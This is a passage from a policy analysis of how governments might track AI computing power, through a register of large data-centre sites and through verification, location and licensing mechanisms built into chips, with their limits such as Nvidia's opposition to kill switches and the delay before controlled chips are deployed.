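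Registration would take little effort, because utilities already know who their largest customers are. It would cover Corsicana, Denton and Childress, along with sites whose tenants have not been named. A requirement to report changes of tenant would also cover the Lake Mariner scenario. The register would have to include on-site power plants, or a developer could avoid it by staying off the grid. Microsoft's part of the Abilene campus, for example, will have its own 900-megawatt plant.

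With the register alone, a government would know where to look but little about what was happening there. A 300-megawatt site could be training a new model or answering chatbot questions, and its power bill might look much the same either way. The register would be most useful for finding GPU clouds that had failed to report their chips or check their customers.

### Building the checks into chips

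Mechanisms built into the chips would stay in place when a building or cluster changed hands. If IREN's chips could be used to verify how much computing a customer had done, it wouldn't matter whether that customer was Microsoft or an unknown startup. A rule based on such mechanisms would cover even a small operator like Bitdeer.

Part of the technology exists. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that lets a customer prove certain facts about its code and data while keeping them hidden. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such a mode to show a regulator that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model. In 2024, these methods were still unproven in commercial use, and researchers had studied proofs about training less than proofs about finished models.

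Location checks are closer to practical use, but they would do little at a known site such as Childress. Foster's proposed operating license would help more, because IREN or its customer would need it before running the machines.

That kind of control is also the most contentious. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could exploit them. Foreign buyers might also prefer chips that the US government can't switch off. One company's design wouldn't be enough, since the chips at former miners' sites come from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

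The biggest drawback is delay. Chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s are already running without such controls, and many will be useful for years. Unless Congress acts quickly, most of the chips Anthropic installs at Corsicana in 2027 and 2028 will probably lack them too.
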